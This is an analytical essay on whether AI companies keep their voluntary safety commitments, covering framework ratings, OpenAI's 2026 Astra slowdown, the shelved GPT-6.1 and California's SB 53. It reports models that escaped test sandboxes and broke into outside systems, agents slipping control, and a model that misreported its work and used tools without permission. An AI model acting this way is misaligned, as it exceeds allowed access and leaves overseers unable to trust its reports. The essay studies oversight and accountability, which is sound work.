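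The number of companies with a framework has not grown since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all 20 companies that have now signed. Twelve have a framework, and six have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM has summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by the research institute GovAI, still counted twelve. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework.

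Twelve of the 20 signatories (60%) have published the safety framework they promised to publish by early 2025. That is a low rate for writing a policy, which is much easier than following one. The pledge may have led some of the twelve to publish, but not all of them, because Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

### Grading the frameworks

The count does not distinguish detailed frameworks from vague ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, graded the contents of the twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Their standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

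The assessment used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risks, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it would accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Each company's framework receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

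The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Much of the shortfall is therefore in areas that at least one competitor's framework already covers.

The widest gap was in governance, where a company that copied the best existing passages would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a post resembling an executive risk officer. The reason so few companies promise such appointments is probably that an officer or auditor could get in the way of a release. Expense doesn't explain it, because these appointments are cheap compared with holding back a model. Most frameworks also use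 wording that leaves pausing development to the company's discretion.

These scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that scored 34%.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. A panel of seven experts then grades each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averages the grades. The experts decide how much each indicator counts.

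The table compares the three ratings for companies that appear in at least two of them. On the institute's scale, an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
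| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not rated |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The other four companies in the index scored below 1: Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people, was the weakest area. The best grade there was a D+.

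Since the previous edition, OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's has risen from D to D+. These shifts may be partly due to changes in method, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel.

Not every indicator measures whether a company keeps its promises. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A company could reject that call and still keep every commitment it has made. The experts also gave some credit just for signing safety commitments. Z.ai got a D- for safety frameworks partly on that basis, although it published no framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

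### Whether the raters agree

The raters largely agree on the order of the companies. Eight companies appear in both of the first two columns, and the rank correlation between their scores is about 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). The institute and Stelling and colleagues have five companies in common and rank them in the same order, except that Google and Meta swap places.

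Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google because Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios and makes firmer promises about monitoring models after release, while Google's uses more conditional wording. They note that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, scored 20% on another rating, AI Lab Watch, and Meta scored 5%. Ratings that also count safety research and reports on individual models tend to favour Google.

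The raters agree much less on how good any company is. Google scored 77% against a short list of loosely worded promises and 20% against standards taken from the nuclear and aviation industries. An early academic grading by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which compared company policies with British government guidance, gave Google DeepMind 75%. None of these numbers is a compliance rate like ESA's, so it would be wrong to say that AI companies keep 52% or 18% of their promises.

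The raters' agreement on the order is also weaker evidence than it appears, because their ratings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, and it took some of its research data from AI Lab Watch. All the raters read many of the same company documents, so a misleading document could distort all their ratings.

In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the companies directly, and six of the first seven White House signatories replied. Wang and colleagues report that the replies gave evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on information sharing, outside reports of flaws and public reporting. These results broadly match Wang and colleagues' own findings, but both rely on what companies said about themselves.

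The institute's grades for current harms come closer to tracking, because they draw on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions put to the model itself. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, where it had published little, but a C- for current harms, partly because its model did better on the benchmarks than reviewers expected. A company that discloses little can therefore still have a reasonably well-behaved model. But benchmarks can't show whether a company tested for weapons-related abilities before release, or what it would have done if it had found them.

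### Objections and replies

The commitments are vaguely worded, so companies and raters sometimes disagree about what counts as keeping them. Meta said it had fulfilled the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave that material no credit under this commitment, because they took sharing to mean something beyond public disclosure. In another dispute, Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but never said that the programme covered its AI systems.

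Cohere left nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of models copying themselves out of its framework, arguing that research on how likely these risks are is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could differ, and a reader who shares Cohere's doubts about that research might have scored it higher. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

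The most serious objection to these scores is that a company may do more than it can safely publish. The Future of Life Institute accepts this objection for the security of model weights and leaves the subject out of its index because companies so rarely disclose their practices. Wang and colleagues give a company zero on an indicator if it discloses nothing. They note that at least one company had published evidence for each of their security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover only things a company ought to make public. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, but in their view this exposure is part of what makes a framework useful for holding the company to account.

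None of these replies addresses companies that write a good document and don't follow it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a report on the model's tests. Outsiders noticed because the report was supposed to be public. They would find it much harder to notice a skipped internal test. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on the company's own survey answers, and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

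Wang and colleagues recommend progress reports about six months after a commitment. These would reduce the number of zero scores that reflect only a lack of disclosure. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. But readers would still have to take the company's word for anything that happened in private.

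## What AI companies did when a commitment became costly

Many of the promises that raters score require almost no sacrifice from a company, much as a satellite in a low orbit meets the 25-year rule without any effort by its operator. We learn more from satellites that need a manoeuvre, because their operators have to give something up to comply. The comparable cases in AI are those in which a commitment required a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as withhold a finished model.

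Only a handful of these episodes are public, far too few to calculate a rate. In some, the company kept its commitment on time, while in others it kept it late, rewrote it or broke it. People can disagree about which of these happened, because each company both writes and interprets its own commitments.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during internal testing and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to MacRumors (2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable, unreleased model.

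In early August, OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, might be good enough at hacking to count as "Critical", the highest level in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

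This is the closest AI counterpart to a satellite that needs a manoeuvre. OpenAI had written the instruction sixteen months earlier, and its own tests now suggested that the instruction applied.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*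 (2026) reported the pause that day.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. The period from the first public warning to the launch lasted 27 days.

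The company said that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a sum. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

Whether OpenAI kept the exact terms of its commitment depends on what "halt further development" covers. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped all work on Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but it stopped only part. The new controls could count as that standard, which would mean that work meeting them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI was still defining these controls while it decided which work could continue, because the 2025 text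 specified when to act but not how much protection would be enough.

In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August the company was still planning that update, and on 1 September it rated Astra against the 2025 definition. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the update would have settled in advance what a Critical standard meant.

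The evidence for releasing Astra came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements over Sol, but the framework doesn't define a sufficient refusal rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed.

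The two-week training pause is weak evidence of the framework's influence, because a company whose models have just hacked another business has strong reasons to tighten security whatever its framework contains. The restrictions specific to Astra are better evidence, because OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools after deciding on 7 August that the model might be Critical. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

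### The model OpenAI decided not to release

At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

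OpenAI confirmed its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company then worked on making later models safer, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI therefore lost the money it had spent training GPT-6.1 and went about a month without a stronger product.

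Did the framework require this? It asks for safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, and it offers five kinds of argument that those safeguards are adequate. The company can argue that the model:

- can't carry out harmful tasks on its own
- has good values and shows very little deception
- reliably follows instructions
- works under oversight that would catch and stop harmful actions
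- has no technical means of causing the harm

A model that sometimes deceives its users does not satisfy the second argument but might still satisfy the fourth. The framework does not set a level of deception at which OpenAI must withhold a model, so the decision was largely at the company's discretion. The decision is good evidence of how cautious OpenAI was in September 2026, but weaker evidence that a written rule constrained the company.

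OpenAI had commercial reasons both for and against postponing the launch. Postponing it meant giving up sales and publicity in a crowded market, but customers who leave an AI system to work unattended have little use for one that misreports its work. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product.

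Politics and staffing may have mattered too. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company had also lost several senior safety staff. In August Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if OpenAI didn't pause, though he considered the company's effort to avoid releasing misaligned models legitimate (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Nothing public shows how much weight OpenAI gave any of these considerations.

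### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. MacRumors explained that a model able to find such weaknesses can also exploit them. In June Anthropic released a version with stronger safeguards for general use. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

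For about two months, Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model. In February it had dropped its best-known promise, to pause training or delay releases, so that promise can't have been the reason. The decision fits the spirit of the Seoul text, in which companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below their threshold. But it doesn't show what Anthropic would do under a rule it disliked, just as moving a satellite out of an orbit that already met the 25-year limit doesn't show what the operator would do under such a rule.

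Self-interest could explain some of Anthropic's restraint. A restricted launch needs less computing power than a general one, large partners are valuable customers, and calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. An attack carried out with Mythos could also have badly damaged the company. Anthropic might well have restricted the model even if it had never published a safety policy.

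### Late and missing documents

The commitments that companies met late were promises to publish documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published a safety report on it, called a model card, on 16 April. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Google said an experimental release didn't yet require a model card. Critics replied that the report was three weeks late because the public was already using the model, and that its first version said little about safety tests. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

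The second case is Elon Musk's company xAI. It had published only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline of 10 February 2025, and it promised to revise the draft within three months. It missed its own deadline in May, as the Midas Project pointed out, and published the final version on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

Writing these documents costs much less than withholding a model, so cost alone doesn't explain the delays. For Google, the main cost would have been delaying the release until the report was ready. By releasing first, it gained several weeks on its rivals, and several weeks in which nobody outside the company could examine its safety tests. xAI had no such excuse, because its framework wasn't holding up any particular launch. It probably gave the work a low priority and expected little to happen if it was late.

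The clearest broken promises also concern publication. Six of the 20 Seoul signatories have still not published a frontier safety framework, and xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of violating its own safety commitments and a new California law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denies this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

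No company in these episodes released a model that it had declared too dangerous under its own framework. This offers limited reassurance, because each company decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, and one that wants to release a model can usually conclude that they are.

### Commitments that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid a burdensome commitment by changing it before it has to be met. In July 2026 the American radio programme Here & Now reported that an outside review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made the two best-known changes openly and published the new wording themselves, so anyone can compare the versions.

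Anthropic's September 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

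Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had confirmed it would no longer pause training or delay releases when a model's abilities outran its safety measures. The policy instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports with provision for outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

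OpenAI's changes are more mixed. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with the version of April 2025.

| Subject | 2023 wording | 2025 wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Only if the risk left after safeguards scores "medium" or below | Once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Less exact |
| Critical hacking ability | Unaided attacks across "all software projects" | Unaided attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
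| Critical ability in AI research | Fully independent research, such as finding and confirming a doubling of efficiency | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Looser |
| Persuading people | A tracked risk with four levels | Outside the framework | Looser |

The change to the hacking threshold made it easier for the slowdown of August 2026 to happen. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after the model broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. That is good evidence that Astra could attack many hardened systems, but it falls well short of showing that it could attack all software. Astra might still have met the alternative test in the 2023 wording, which was based on planning whole attacks.

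One of the two tests in OpenAI's new threshold for AI research requires progress to stay five times faster than in 2024 for several months. OpenAI could therefore confirm the acceleration only after it had been under way for months, and the company acknowledged this by calling the test a lagging indicator. The other test is supposed to give earlier warning of the acceleration the threshold is meant to guard against, but OpenAI would have to decide when an AI researcher counts as superhuman.

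In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected mainly to the standard for releasing models rated High, the level below Critical. He thought many of the listed safeguards pointed in a sensible direction, but that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. He also thought it was impossible to judge OpenAI's security from the framework's general principles. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI scored the remaining risk itself, but it at least had to use a published scale.

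The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

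Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a comparable model with safeguards of 60, OpenAI could lower its own to 61 but no further. Two companies that both followed this clause could never push each other's safeguards down, because neither could be the first to lower its own. But one careless developer could lower the standards of every company with such a clause, since all of them could use that developer as their benchmark. The requirement not to raise the overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that requirement.

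OpenAI didn't invoke the clause when it announced its slowdown in August 2026, even though its main competitor, Anthropic, had decided not to pause. Four days earlier, Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to pause if its protections were inadequate. The company says they were adequate, so that policy might not have changed its decision, but it would have given critics a definite commitment to cite.

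### Learning or loosening

Companies say they revise their frameworks because of what they learn. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of using its policy had revealed benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to reinforce what worked and make its decisions more transparent. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" when it published the 2025 version. It had already described its first risk levels, in 2023, as speculative.

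This argument has considerable merit. In 2023 nobody had tested a model that could break into a hardened operating system, so a threshold written then was bound to be partly guesswork. OpenAI's first framework focused on model releases, but the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. The company admitted afterwards that its monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which models used software tools. A framework that OpenAI could never change would have preserved that gap. By Astra's release, the company had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

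Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for dropping its pause commitment. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its policy, the company adds that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. This reasoning concerns the consequences of pausing and doesn't depend on any discovery about how to make models safe.

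The argument may still be correct. A company that stops alone loses customers and influence, and the danger remains if less careful rivals build the same systems. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause is most likely to be hard to keep when competition is intense, so a company that withdraws it because of competition is abandoning it in the circumstances where it would have mattered.

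OpenAI's experience in August only partly tests whether pausing alone is futile. The company slowed down for a few weeks while its competitors carried on, and it then released a leading model, so a pause of that length evidently did not leave it behind. Anthropic was concerned about a company that stays behind until it has solved a hard safety problem, which could take far longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to share some of this concern, because he told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, according to Siddiqui.

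Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think its rewrite broke the commitment. Some conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do little that would seriously interfere with its business plans.

The restricted release of Mythos, less than two months later, is some evidence against that last prediction. Anthropic held back its strongest model after it had freed itself from the promise to do so. A critic could fairly answer that the restriction also suited the company's business, and that customers and governments could no longer count on the same decision next time. A company can be careful without a binding rule, but outsiders then have to predict its judgement, which may change with its finances or leadership.

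Whether Anthropic broke its commitment or revised it depends partly on what people think it promised. The Seoul text lets companies revise their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons, and Anthropic did both. It would have clearly breached its commitment if its models had become too capable for its safeguards before the new version took effect, but nobody has shown that this happened. Still, people who chose to work for Anthropic, invest in it or support it because it promised to pause had reason to expect that promise to last longer than two and a half years.

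Frequent revision adds to the uncertainty. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The IADC has revised its debris guidelines four times since 2002. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and provides marked-up comparisons for most of the recent ones, but its changelog lists none for version 3.0, which dropped the pause.

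Frequent revision also makes compliance hard to measure. A satellite that retires today faces the same 25-year limit as one that retired in 2010, but an AI company may have a perfect record under its current framework only because it changed the requirements it was about to miss. A useful assessment would compare each decision with the version of the framework in force when the company started training the model, and note any requirement the company loosened between then and the decision.

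### Episodes that nobody hears about

The public cases are a biased sample of the times when a commitment became costly. The table shows how each case became public.

| Episode | Outcome | How outsiders learned of it | Could the company have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra slowdown | Kept, at least in substance | OpenAI announced it | Mostly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Kept, largely by discretion | A newspaper reported it and OpenAI confirmed it | Possibly |
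| Mythos restricted | Restraint without a clear requirement | Anthropic announced it | Yes, by keeping the model secret |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Kept late, though Google disagrees | Outsiders saw that it was missing | No |
| xAI framework | Kept late | Outsiders checked the date | No |
| Anthropic's pause promise | Rewritten | Anthropic published the new text | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Rewritten | OpenAI published the new text | No |
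| Six missing Seoul frameworks | Broken | Outsiders counted them | No |

All three decisions to hold a model back appear as successes, and every late or broken promise concerns a document. This doesn't show that companies are better at withholding models than at writing reports, because some successes and failures are easier to see than others. A company can win praise by announcing that it withheld a model, but it has reason to keep quiet if it skips an internal safeguard. Anyone can notice a missing report, while one published on time is unlikely to make the news.

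The effect can be large. Let K be the number of commitments that companies kept at some cost and B the number they broke. If a is the chance that a kept commitment becomes public and b is the chance that a broken one does, then:

apparent share kept = (K × a) / (K × a + B × b)

The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If companies kept half of their commitments to hold models back, publicised 60% of the ones they kept, and outsiders discovered 10% of the breaches, companies would appear to have kept 86%. If companies also kept half of their promises to publish, but only 10% of the kept promises attracted any attention and outsiders noticed 40% of the broken ones, they would appear to have kept 20%.

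Some restraint must also go unreported. A company that finds a fault in a model and retrains it before anyone outside the company learns of the fault may have incurred a cost to keep its commitment without leaving any public record.

A company may not know about its failures. Axios reported that Anthropic found evidence of its models breaking into real systems only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

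## AI commitments under law and outside audit

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than criticism. Other governments have passed similar laws, and officials and customers have begun to use much older laws against the same developers.

### How a company's own framework becomes enforceable

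SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, requires these larger companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without human supervision, or a model that evades control.

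The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. But the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If it writes that it will test every model for a certain ability before release, it has to run those tests. The FCC similarly fined Dish for missing a disposal height that Dish itself had proposed. A company that writes only that it may consider testing has promised almost nothing that a court could enforce.

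Large developers also have some duties that don't depend on what they wrote:

- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.
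- If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. OpenAI receives $1 million a month from just 5,000 subscribers to its $200 plan, so the fine alone would hardly persuade it to delay a leading model. Bad publicity and further lawsuits could cost much more.

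SB 53 doesn't provide for an inspector either. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53* lists those audits among the provisions that legislators left out of the new law. A company that uses no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, points out that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they report a violation, but legislators removed contractors from that protection.

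### The missing risk tiers

The most specific public accusation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with the law. The framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, OpenAI committed to place every new model in one of three risk tiers, each with different protective measures (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

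In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, with the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini and Nolan found no risk tiers in the safety reports for any of the three. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its approach was still based on its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published assessments of these models, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations.

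Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, so the dispute is about what the law requires. If OpenAI assigned tiers but did not publish them, it seems not to have met the requirement to publish summaries of assessments made under its framework. If it never assigned them, it seems not to have followed the framework. Its best defence is that its Preparedness Framework tests served as the promised assessments.

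That defence is plausible for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published detailed results and rated Astra Critical. It is weaker for loss of control. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is meant to have safeguards against misaligned models, but the Midas Project notes that the framework doesn't assess loss of control as a risk in its own right. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include harmful manipulation, so leaving out that tier may not break California law.

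Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If a court counted each missing tier separately, the maximum would be $12 million.

### Why California used older laws

California has announced no penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

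Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and property damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which excludes many near misses that a regulator would want to know about.

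Older laws can give a company's promise legal force even if no AI law mentions it, because a company that describes its safeguards falsely may be deceiving its customers. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its models and how secure its test environments were, and that it broke its own internal policies. Under the unfair competition law, a court can order OpenAI to change its practices and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53.

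According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. Companies rarely volunteer such information. Bonta says OpenAI still refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the office, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI Models*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

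### The first year in California, and the laws in Europe and New York

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design and disclose their safety practices, and government bodies then verify their claims.

The first year produced more disclosure than verification. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models, improve reporting of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Officials also have to decide how detailed a framework must be and how to sort the incident reports they receive. The report's contributors know the system well, but some have ties to the parties involved. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic,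 another the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser OpenAI.

The first official data are due in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly reports on critical incidents. The reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so, like ESA's debris figures, they won't name those responsible.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws of the same kind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The European Union relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to meet duties in the EU's AI Act that bind them whether they sign or not.

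| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The Attorney General, with no routine audits | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks under a written framework | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement due only from August 2026 |
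| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office, with the Attorney General bringing any suit | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None, as it takes effect in January 2027 |

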